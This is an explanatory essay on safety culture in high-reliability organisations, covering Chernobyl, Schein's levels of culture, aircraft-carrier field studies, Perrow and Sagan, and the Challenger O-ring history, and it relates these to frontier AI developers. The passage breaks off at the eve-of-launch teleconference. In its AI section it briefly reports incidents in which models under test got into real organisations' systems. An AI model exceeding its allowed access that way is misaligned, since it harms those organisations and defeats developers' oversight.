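# Safety culture and self-assessment in high-reliability organisations, and what they offer AI developers

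## Safety culture, high-reliability organisations and AI developers: the basic ideas

Safety culture is the set of shared values, practices and assumptions that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety. It includes behaviour that rules alone cannot determine, such as whether a technician reports an odd reading, whether the manager listens, and whether anyone stops a job that is already running late. The term began in nuclear power and spread to aviation, spaceflight, oil and medicine. Some researchers and regulators now ask the same questions about the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

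### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine, as it spun down without steam, could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. During the test, the power of the Unit 4 reactor surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. Electrical specialists had written the procedure, and because the staff saw the test as an electrical matter, they seem to have given little thought to its effect on the reactor. The operators let the reactor's power fall far below the planned level, pulled almost all the control rods out of the core and blocked an automatic shutdown that would have ended the test.

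That August, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, held a review meeting in Vienna, where Soviet engineers briefed more than 500 experts. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) then took a week to write the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The group traced the root cause to the "human element" and asked for better training, audits to prevent complacency, and staff who stayed aware of the possible effects of any departure from procedure. They also said that a "nuclear safety culture" was needed to supplement written procedures, but the report put the phrase in quotation marks and hardly explained it.

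Five years later, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, defined safety culture as the traits and attitudes, in organisations and in people, that ensure "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of any other aim. The definition covers structure as well as attitude. Managers provide policies, staffing, audits and clear responsibilities, and individuals respond to them. Because attitudes are invisible, the IAEA's advisers proposed looking for visible signs, and they ended with a long set of questions for organisations to ask themselves. They went into such detail because they expected anyone who read a general description of good safety culture to answer, "But this is what we do already".

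The definition has a gap, because people can't judge whether an issue got the attention it deserved unless they know how significant it is. The Chernobyl staff gave their test roughly the attention that an electrical test deserves, and much of their error was thinking of it as one. The 1991 wording also describes only a good safety culture. In *Safety Culture* (2024), a US National Academies committee writing about aviation used the term more neutrally, for the priority that an organisation gives to safety, whether high or low.

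In 1986, INSAG relied on Soviet officials, who blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. After two Soviet committees produced new evidence, INSAG used the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) to shift much of the blame to the reactor's design and weak regulation. Some of the "violations" it had listed earlier, such as running the reactor at very low power, had broken no rule at the time. The emergency rods also had a design fault that could briefly raise the power in part of the core, instead of cutting it, when they dropped from their highest position. Engineers had noticed this at the Ignalina plant in 1983, and nobody had corrected it. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had exposed related weaknesses, but Chernobyl's operators never learned what had caused it. INSAG still thought the operators had made bad decisions, but it now found that safety culture had been deficient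 in the design offices and the regulator as much as in the control room. It also admitted that in 1986 it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to construct another.

### Artefacts, stated values and basic assumptions

These reports relied heavily on the word "culture" but had little theory behind it. The theory that nuclear specialists later adopted came from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, described culture as what a group learns as it solves the problems of surviving and holding together, and then teaches to newcomers as the correct way to see things. An observer can study it at three levels. Artefacts are what the observer sees and hears, such as buildings, dress, documents and behaviour. Stated values, which Schein called espoused values, are the principles and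 priorities that members profess. Basic assumptions are beliefs so taken for granted that members do not state them.

Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, described workers in New York who went down into manholes on a hot day without their safety glasses. The missing glasses are the artefact, which an inspector can count and may well put down to carelessness. The stated value is the rule about glasses, along with the company's professed commitment to safety, which its workers may well repeat. To get below that level, a consultant Schein knew would ask a group of workers what their important rules were, whether it was ever all right to break one, and if so, why. The manhole workers went without glasses because the glasses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. The underlying assumption, which no safety policy contains, is that a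 competent worker gets the job done and breaks a rule that prevents it. Schein saw something similar at a power company, where the wish to do a job efficiently and elegantly often outweighed the rules for doing it with complete safety. A manager who understands the assumption might buy glasses that do not fog instead of ordering more inspections.

The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), a training guide, applied the same levels to nuclear plants. "Safety is the top priority" is a typical stated value. The guide's examples of basic assumptions include the beliefs that people have to take risks to meet targets and that a properly designed plant is inherently safe. Someone who believes the design makes the plant safe has little reason to look for a fault like the one in Chernobyl's emergency rods.

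Safety climate is what employees say about safety at one moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. Schein called climate a surface manifestation of culture. According to the IAEA guide, culture is the lasting background, while climate is shorter-lived and people are more aware of it. *Safety Culture* (Bisbey et al., 2019) also treats safety culture as fairly stable and slow to form. If the manhole workers had been asked in a questionnaire whether they valued safety, most would probably have truthfully answered yes.

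Another weakness of surveys, which Schein pointed out in 1990, is that whoever writes the questions has already decided which topics matter. Surveys also miss the people who don't reply. The safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration got answers from 30% of its staff in 2022 and 37% in 2023, while the US nuclear regulator's surveys have response rates of 70% or more. The National Academies committee therefore valued such surveys mainly as a way to start conversations, and much less for their scores.

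Schein doubted that each organisation has one safety culture. Culture belongs to groups, and a company's executives, engineers and operators may each have their own view of what safety requires. A group also needs some shared history before it has a culture, so a firm with high turnover may have no overall culture. Schein ends his 2014 paper by denying that any ideal safety culture exists.

### High-reliability organisations and the thin accident record

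A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dated the study of such organisations to the mid-1980s, when Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began work at the University of California, Berkeley, and Karl Weick soon joined them. The Berkeley group studied US air traffic control, flight operations on Navy aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity grid that included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, all from the inside. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, Psych Safety's summary of a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes the group's central puzzle, which was why these organisations were far more reliable than theorists expected of anyone running such dangerous and tightly interconnected technology. Later researchers condensed the answer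 into five principles.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that could not rely on trial and error because one error might end the whole industry. Nuclear operators came to a similar view after Chernobyl. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators because an event at any one plant affects all the others (WANO, 2026).

Most everyday safety work relies on counting accidents. A factory with 200 hand injuries a year can fit a new guard to its machines and see whether the number falls. Reactor explosions are too rare for this. Before the Chernobyl accident, reactors of the same type, the RBMK, had run for about 100 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year), and Unit 4 had been the most successful of them, according to the IAEA report of 1986. If accidents happen at random, at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 100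 reactor-years is *e* to the power of −100*r*, which is still 5% when *r* is 0.03. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, the clean record could not rule out three accidents per hundred reactor-years, or about one every two years across the fifteen RBMK reactors that the Soviet Union had brought into operation. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 reactor-years, the operators would have needed some 30,000 reactor-years without an accident.

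Organisations in this position need something they can observe earlier, such as near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* treats near misses as early warnings and as a chance to fix a weakness before it does damage. But people have to recognise the warnings. The Soviet experts told the Vienna meeting that their 100 reactor-years had included no "precursor" of the accident. INSAG suspected even then that they might be using the word narrowly, and the events at Leningrad and Ignalina confirmed this when they came to light. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*, Valery Legasov, the head of the Soviet delegation, declared at the closing session that a similar accident "is not possible anywhere in the world". He also urged experts to go over their systems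 again and again.

The Soviet nuclear industry had the information it needed, but whether people report such information, pass it on and act on it depends on their habits and assumptions. Studying culture is useful in practice because an outsider can examine these before an accident happens.

The case has limits, partly because the arithmetic applies to the good organisations too. Air traffic controllers handle so many flights that years without a collision are strong evidence of safety, but a single nuclear plant that has gone a decade without an accident may just have been lucky. People are also tempted to blame culture after every disaster. Reiman and Rollenhagen's *Safety Culture* gives a long list of accidents in which others had found a weak safety culture to be a factor, from the Piper Alpha oil platform and the space shuttle Challenger to Fukushima. The list leaves out organisations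 that had the same bad habits but no accident.

### What a frontier AI developer does

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings inside the model, first on enormous quantities of text and then on tasks where the company rewards good results. Engineers do not program the model's abilities directly, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it. Before a release, testers check whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives users or evades the limits set on it. The company then adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and restricting who has access. Finally, someone decides whether staff may use the model and whether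 customers may.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out one procedure for these decisions. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, OpenAI does not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Everyone in this process works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

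So a good deal depends on what those people do when a safeguard takes extra time, money or computing power. Several companies sell competing models, and if one spends an extra month on testing, a rival may release first. Safety specialists call this production pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, costs or competition to spend less time on safety. In August 2026 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new controls at 20% during development, while the company was also holding back some of its advanced training.

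Outsiders see little of how staff make these choices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, only in some cases, models it uses internally. The document explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires, but the public mostly has to take the company's word for how well staff follow them. In Schein's terms, outsiders can see some of the company's artefacts and many of its stated values.

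AI developers also have a limited safety record to learn from, and theirs is less informative in one respect. The 100 reactor-years at Chernobyl and its sister plants came from a single type of reactor, whereas AI developers replace their models within months, so a clean record with one model is weak evidence about the next. There have been warnings, though. According to eWeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models under test got into the systems of real organisations.

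It is an open question how much of the older industries' experience applies to AI developers. Schein warned that a safety programme that works well in construction or mining might be useless in a nuclear plant, because the dangers and the people differ. AI developers are also young (Anthropic was founded in 2021) and have grown fast, so it is unclear how much shared history their staff have to base a culture on.

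### Kinds of evidence

Researchers who spend months among aircraft carrier crews or air traffic controllers can describe how these people catch errors, but without a comparison group they cannot tell whether those habits produce the good safety record. Accident investigators can often reconstruct who knew what, and when, but they work with hindsight, and their findings depend heavily on who supplies the facts, as INSAG's reversal on Chernobyl showed. Expert frameworks, such as the IAEA's later lists of traits, record what experienced people agree on, but that agreement does not show that the traits make an organisation safer.

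In a self-assessment, an organisation's own trained staff study its safety culture. They know where to look and understand the jargon, but they may share the assumptions they are supposed to find. Outsiders carrying out an independent assessment are less likely to share those assumptions, but they usually know the organisation less well. Statistical studies can establish whether sites with better survey scores have fewer injuries or accidents, but they cannot easily establish which came first, and they have very few disasters to analyse. Trials, in which researchers change something for some groups and not others, are the best way to establish cause. However, they can do this only for everyday behaviour and common injuries, because explosions are too rare to count within the length of a trial.

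The evidence on AI developers is newer and patchier. A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised, but not of what it does. Current and former staff can describe the company from the inside, but those who speak up may not be typical. A well-documented incident can show how people responded to a warning when acting on it would have delayed their work, but only on that one occasion.

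## What field studies of high-reliability organisations found

The Berkeley group started work in 1984. La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, Roberts a psychologist and Rochlin a physicist. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte got them places aboard two US Navy carriers. They held an opening workshop on one of them, the USS Carl Vinson, with people from air traffic control and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company. Roberts recalls that managers from all three organisations thought they faced the same difficulties.

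Questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use because the researchers knew too little about the organisations to write good questions. Instead, they mostly watched people work and talked to them, individually and in groups. They followed the aircraft carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise, under four captains in all, from training off California to the South China Sea, and Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reports that their work at the power company began with the departments that ran the grid and generated electricity, and that they added its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant later.

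### On the flight deck

High turnover and gaps in the manuals would normally be expected to make an aircraft carrier work badly. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that half the officers left each year and almost the whole crew changed every forty months. The manuals covered single tasks in detail but hardly explained how to fit them together. People learned how to do this on the ship, largely from chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists who had spent years in one trade.

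The carrier often ran on orders passed down a steep military hierarchy, as the researchers expected, but flight operations were much flatter. The lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flying immediately if he saw danger, without asking anyone. Officers might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they did not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him in public if he was right. Safety specialists call this stop authority, the recognised right of a named person or group to halt work on safety grounds. Carriers needed it because events on the deck moved too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Planning the next day's flying was slower but also fairly collegial. Officers from different units argued over the plan, each resisting demands that would endanger their own people, and a superior stepped in only when they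 could not agree.

Landings show how the crew caught each other's mistakes. A landing jet hooks a steel cable stretched across the deck, and four arresting-gear engines below brake the jet. Separate teams set the engines by hand for each aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can make the cable tear out the jet's hook, and too light a setting can let the jet roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Crew members in two other places repeated every setting, and as many as a dozen people listened in. The talk sounded like chatter to an outsider. Experienced sailors barely listened to the words, but they reacted almost instantly to anything that did not fit the routine.

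By April 1987, the aircraft carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings of its arresting-gear engines, with no recorded case of a wrong setting that lost an aircraft. Experienced personnel estimated that the entire fleet had made only six or seven such errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues converted this into a rate of about one per million settings, which is impressive. At that rate, a ship with a million settings has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the Enterprise's record is little evidence that it was better than the other carriers.

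The Navy's longer record is also hard to interpret. According to Flight Safety Australia, the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these totals cover all naval aircraft, and the Navy also changed its equipment over those decades, adding angled decks, better landing aids and radar control of the approach. The effect of the crews' habits cannot be separated from that of the equipment using these figures alone.

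Air traffic controllers had an easier time in some ways. They trained for a long time, stayed in the job and kept aircraft fixed distances apart, such as five miles, which left a generous margin. But when traffic grew heavy, La Porte and Consolini saw colleagues gather round a busy controller's screen to help look for trouble, which resembled what they had seen on the flight deck.

### Five principles, with examples

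In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld drew on this work and other cases to ask what people in such organisations pay attention to from moment to moment. They described five habits and called the combination collective mindfulness. Hospitals have since built safety programmes on these habits.

Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible sign that something is wrong with the whole system, and rewarding people who admit mistakes. When one sailor reported a lost tool, all the ship's aircraft were grounded, and the sailor received a commendation. Weick told Coutu a similar story in *Sense and Reliability*. After a Redstone missile went out of control during testing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun sent champagne to an engineer who admitted that he might have short-circuited it. The engineer was right, and his admission avoided an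 expensive redesign. Weick and colleagues also cite Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them, so a low count of reported errors may be a bad sign.

Reluctance to simplify is the habit of distrusting neat accounts of a situation. Staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail, according to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout based on a later book by Weick and Sutcliffe. Weick gives the example of nuclear workers who have to shut down an air supply system. They check the system itself rather than rely on the blueprints, because someone may have added valves or pipes since the blueprints were drawn.

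Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) also describes a case where the habit was missing. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico lit a planned fire at Cerro Grande to clear dead wood, and the fire escaped, burned down 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage. The book traces part of the trouble to a rating form. The man in charge scored each hazard 1, 2 or 3 and added up the scores, when he should have used 1, 3 or 5. Someone had posted the wrong scale on the internet, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. The burn was rated low to moderate in complexity. On the right scale it would have been rated moderate to high, which called for more firefighters on the spot and in reserve.

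Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to current front-line work. The chatter during landings served this purpose. Nuclear control-room operators likewise work to keep their days dull, as Weick put it to Coutu, by noticing when an automatic system has responded oddly and adjusting something before a problem develops.

Commitment to resilience means being able to cope when something goes wrong despite precautions. Rochlin and colleagues found that, because a carrier has no room for a spare crew, most officers could do several jobs besides their own. Some teams, such as the one on the bridge, normally worked below capacity so that they could take over another team's tasks. The crew directed combat from a single, rather vulnerable room, but every task done there had a backup elsewhere on the carrier or on nearby ships.

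Deference to expertise means decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The 1999 paper called it "underspecification of structures", and the plainer name came later. The standard example is a sailor who halts flight operations because he sees a loose cable. According to Roberts, decisions were made this way in emergencies and busy periods but followed the hierarchy in quiet hours. The opposite happened at the Cerro Grande fire. At three in the morning the man in charge of the fire asked for twenty fresh firefighters, and the dispatcher replied that the request would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. The crew arrived at eleven, and by one in the afternoon the fire was out of control.

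### Perrow's objection and Sagan's test

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, had already argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies no amount of such care would be enough. He called a system interactively complex if its parts could affect each other in ways that its designers had not planned and its operators could not see. He called it tightly coupled if trouble spread quickly, with little slack or time to step in. He argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, which he called a normal accident because it follows from the system's design.

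His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had power, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Each fault was minor, and each of the operators' decisions made sense given what they believed.

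Perrow also argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control and strict drill, because there is no time to debate. If the system is also interactively complex, it needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, because nobody at the top can foresee what will happen. He thought an organisation could not provide both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

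The carriers seem to be a counterexample to Perrow's argument, since their crews kept to the hierarchy in routine work and passed authority to the people on the deck when the pace picked up. They are a good counterexample for the kinds of trouble that crews had rehearsed, but Perrow's argument is about accidents that nobody has rehearsed, because nobody knew the parts could interact that way. Air traffic control is an even weaker counterexample, because aircraft are kept five miles apart, and Perrow's dangerous systems don't have that kind of slack.

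In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views and, as Bourrier notes, called one optimistic and the other pessimistic. He chose US nuclear weapons because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's view, since the country had gone more than forty years without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. If the optimists were right, the archives should show few close calls and an organisation that learned from them, but Sagan found many close calls.

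During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop.

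In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a safeguard. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the result might have looked to commanders like a Soviet attack, and they would have lost the aircraft meant to check. Rochlin and colleagues had treated backups as a main source of reliability, but Sagan argued that a backup also adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. He also found that military organisations had reasons to play down close calls, which limited what they learned.

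Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. His evidence is strong against the idea that a clean record shows a well-run system, but it is weaker as a test between the two theories, because neither predicts how many accidents to expect. An optimist can still point out that somebody stopped the fighters in time, and a pessimist can reply that the accident has not happened yet, which no length of clean record would refute.

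Perrow's theory also has trouble explaining its own cases. Hopkins says in *Issues in safety science* that it fails to explain any real accident. Three Mile Island gives this claim some support. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open there had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut back the cooling water. Engineers at the company that made both reactors pressed for a warning to its customers, but Three Mile Island's operators never received one. The accident seems to have resulted more from the industry's failure to learn from a near miss than from a combination of failures nobody could have foreseen.

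### Choosing organisations that had succeeded

Most criticism of the Berkeley studies concerns how the group chose its cases. It picked organisations that already seemed to do far better than expected, and it never meant to draw a larger sample and test it. Roberts admits that most research in the field "still selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose organisations by the result they want to explain. Suppose every good carrier has constant cross-checking chatter. If carriers with bad records have it too, the chatter doesn't explain the good records, but researchers who visit only good carriers can't discover this. The group would also have needed to study carriers with similar aircraft and missions but more accidents.

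*Managing the Unexpected* shows that people at Cerro Grande ignored small failures and simplified too much, but it looked for these faults after the outcome was known. That leaves the gap open, because plenty of other planned burns may have had tired crews and careless ratings without escaping. Bourrier's own fieldwork comes closer to a comparison. At four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, she found that staff at some often departed from formal procedures while staff at others seldom did, and she attributed the difference to how each plant organised the work. Her finding explains why people bend rules, but it doesn't show whether the plants where they did so less were safer.

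Nobody has said how few accidents make an organisation highly reliable. Weick wrote of organisations that have "fewer than their fair share" of accidents, and he was willing to include restaurant kitchens. According to the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs*, the first organisations studied had run almost free of error, "in the researchers' view in any case". Nancy Leveson and colleagues added in 2009 that reliability and safety are different. A power station that shuts down at every doubtful reading is safe but an unreliable source of electricity, while a machine can reliably do exactly what its designers specified and still kill someone.

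Without a threshold it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Carriers do have accidents. According to Stars and Stripes' *Investigators piece together what caused Kitty Hawk jet accident*, an arresting cable snapped on the USS Kitty Hawk in January 2005, injuring six people and letting a jet fall into the sea, and the admiral in charge blamed a series of small errors. Twenty years later another carrier lost an aircraft when a poorly maintained cable failed, and also collided with a merchant ship near the Suez Canal, according to Paradies (2025), a safety consultant. After the US submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001, a patient-safety newsletter wrote that the submarine's culture had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours" (APSF, 2003). If an organisation stops counting as highly reliable as soon as it has an accident, no accident can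 be evidence against the theory.

In reply, the theorists point to six criteria that Rochlin set out in 1993, which describe the organisation's situation and do not include a low accident rate. The organisation must stay safe to be allowed to operate at all, must also deliver a high level of service, cannot easily trade one for the other, and dares not learn its main task by trial and error. Rochlin came to regret the label and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Under these criteria an organisation can have an accident and still belong to the group, which removes the circularity but means that membership is no longer evidence that its methods work.

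La Porte said that the group's work followed on from Perrow's and did not compete with it. Perrow disagreed, and suspected the researchers of "going native", or getting too close to the people they studied to judge them. The 1987 article gives some support to his suspicion. Rochlin and colleagues addressed it to "our gracious host, the Navy community", and argued for protecting the carriers' budget for time at sea. But Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which seldom record the small corrections people make on days when nothing does. The Berkeley researchers saw those corrections first-hand, and their descriptions of how people work remain valuable even if the explanation of the safety record is unproven.

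### Conditions the practices relied on

The practices also developed in an unusual setting, where equipment changed slowly. Carriers had changed a great deal since the 1940s, but gradually, and crews resisted new equipment unless a unit had already used it and shown it was better. Operators who read advanced radar still logged the data in grease pencil. Air traffic control changed its equipment even more rarely. This stability matters because a sailor can spot a deviation from routine in a second only if the routine has lasted long enough to learn.

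Flight deck crews made between 600 and 1,000 arresting-gear settings on a busy day, and they learned within moments of each landing whether they had got the setting right. Nuclear operators get less of this quick feedback, and Weick described them as preoccupied with failures they seldom see. They have to make an effort to stay alert, whereas work on a flight deck more or less forces people to.

All this cost a lot. A carrier had people who were "just watching", teams working below capacity, and long stretches at sea for practice. Unlike AI developers, the Navy, the air traffic controllers and a regulated power company had no rival ready to take their customers if they paused for a week.

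The researchers followed one carrier whose pre-deployment training the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. This training, known as a workup, took months and built up from single aircraft to crowded decks. The crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise at sea. They got through, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Rochlin and colleagues thought the Navy's can-do spirit made this worse, because officers were reluctant to say "we're not ready" until well after they should have.

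## The Challenger accident: how a known fault became acceptable

Before every space shuttle launch, NASA made its contractors certify in writing that their hardware was ready. Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, signed for the Challenger on 9 January 1986 without mentioning a fault that its engineers had been studying for years. On 28 January the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint low on the right-hand booster, where hot gas had destroyed the seals. The commissioners published testimony and internal memos that document the fault from a 1977 test to the night before the launch.

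### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a steel tube in four segments, which crews stacked near the launch pad. Each booster therefore had three "field joints", and each shuttle had six. Another joint attached the nozzle. At a field joint, a tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the 12-foot-wide case and closed the gap, and a layer of putty kept the hot gas away from them. The designers expected the rising pressure at ignition to push on the putty, squeeze the air behind it and force the primary ring into the gap. The secondary ring would seal the joint if the primary did not.

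Engineers looked for two kinds of damage when they took recovered boosters apart. "Erosion" meant that hot gas had burned away part of a ring, often because a thin jet had come through a hole in the putty. "Blow-by" meant that gas had got past a ring before it sealed, leaving soot behind the ring. Blow-by was more alarming because a ring lost rubber much faster if it had not yet sealed. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, described the process as a race between erosion and sealing.

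The original design allowed neither damage to the O-rings nor gas leaking past them. NASA and Thiokol had not expected gas to reach the rings at all, so they had not defined a safe amount of damage. A single scorched ring therefore showed that the joint did not work as its designers thought, even if nothing had leaked.

There had been earlier signs of trouble with the design. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 largely because it was cheap, although the selection board ranked it last of four bidders on design and development. In 1977 Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at high pressure. Its engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch, so the metal pressed less tightly on the rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then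 drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one of which warned of "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to the second memo. Thiokol doubted the measurements, and in 1985 the two sides agreed to resolve the dispute with a "referee" test, which they had not finished when the Challenger flew.

### How the accepted damage grew

| Date | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
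| November 1981, 2nd flight | Erosion of 0.053 inch in a primary ring, the deepest in any field joint before the accident | Omitted from the next flight's top-level review and from Marshall's problem-tracking system |
| 1982, ground tests | The secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Joint reclassified in December as having no reliable backup; waiver of the backup rule in March 1983 |
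| February 1984, 10th flight | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Fly, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985, 15th flight | Blow-by in both boosters at 53°F, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985, 17th flight | A nozzle primary ring that never sealed, and erosion of the secondary | A formal launch constraint in July, then a waiver for each of the next six flights |
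| October 1985, 22nd flight | Blow-by in two field joints at 75°F | Omitted from the next flight's top-level review |

The 1982 reclassification should have stopped people relying on the secondary ring. NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive the failure of one part, and Marshall had now accepted that this joint might not. NASA waived the rule less than a week before the next launch. Two shuttle managers told investigators that the waiver was issued so that flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection. Many managers still believed that the secondary ring would work unless the parts fitted unusually badly, and kept citing it as a reason to tolerate damage to the primary ring. When a former head of the shuttle programme explained this reasoning, Rogers said it sounded "almost contradictory".

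NASA and Thiokol had originally expected no damage to the rings, but in 1984 they began judging damage against a numerical limit. Thiokol calculated that a jet could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of about 5%, and the calculation assumed that the primary ring had sealed. Later a ring sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of it, and managers began to speak of a wide margin. Erosion also looked rare, because engineers had found it in only 6 of 171 field joints, according to a hearing chart on NASA's website, and every primary ring in those joints had still sealed. One commissioner suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, that the amount of damage considered acceptable for flight had risen as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed, at least for the case where a primary ring had failed.

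A safety check caused some of the damage. After assembly, crews pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure, but this also made holes in the putty, which later let jets of hot gas through. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% when crews doubled the pressure to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88% at 200. Engineers at both NASA and Thiokol knew this, but they accepted the holes because they wanted to be sure that the primary ring could seal. Knowing the cause probably also made the damage less worrying.

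On the April 1985 flight, the nozzle's primary ring lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle, people should also have doubted it for the field joints. Mulloy answered that the ring had probably been faulty from the start and that the weaker leak check had missed it. Under Marshall's rules, a launch constraint barred flying until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy took it to mean checking before each flight that the latest damage was still within past experience. He waived the constraint six times, and the two levels of management above Marshall did not know it existed.

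Information about the cold had disappeared in a similar way. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing at Marshall included a warning that low temperature made blow-by more likely. By the top-level review nine days later, the briefing had been cut to a one-page chart that left temperature out.

Thiokol's engineers grew more worried that summer. In their bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. The joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. On 31 July Boisjoly sent his vice-president a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, to make sure managers understood how serious the problem was. He wrote that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Thiokol set up a task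 force, but in October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with it, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

In August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the history of the damage, called for faster work on a fix and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing this one while his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, an entry Mulloy later called a mistake.

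### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected the temperature at Kennedy Space Center in Florida to drop to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight and to be 26°F at launch time. Ebeling gathered the engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah, who were alarmed by the forecast. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, told them to prepare a recommendation and said the engineers should make the decision. At 8:45 that evening, staff in Utah, Alabama and Florida began a conference call, with charts sent by fax.

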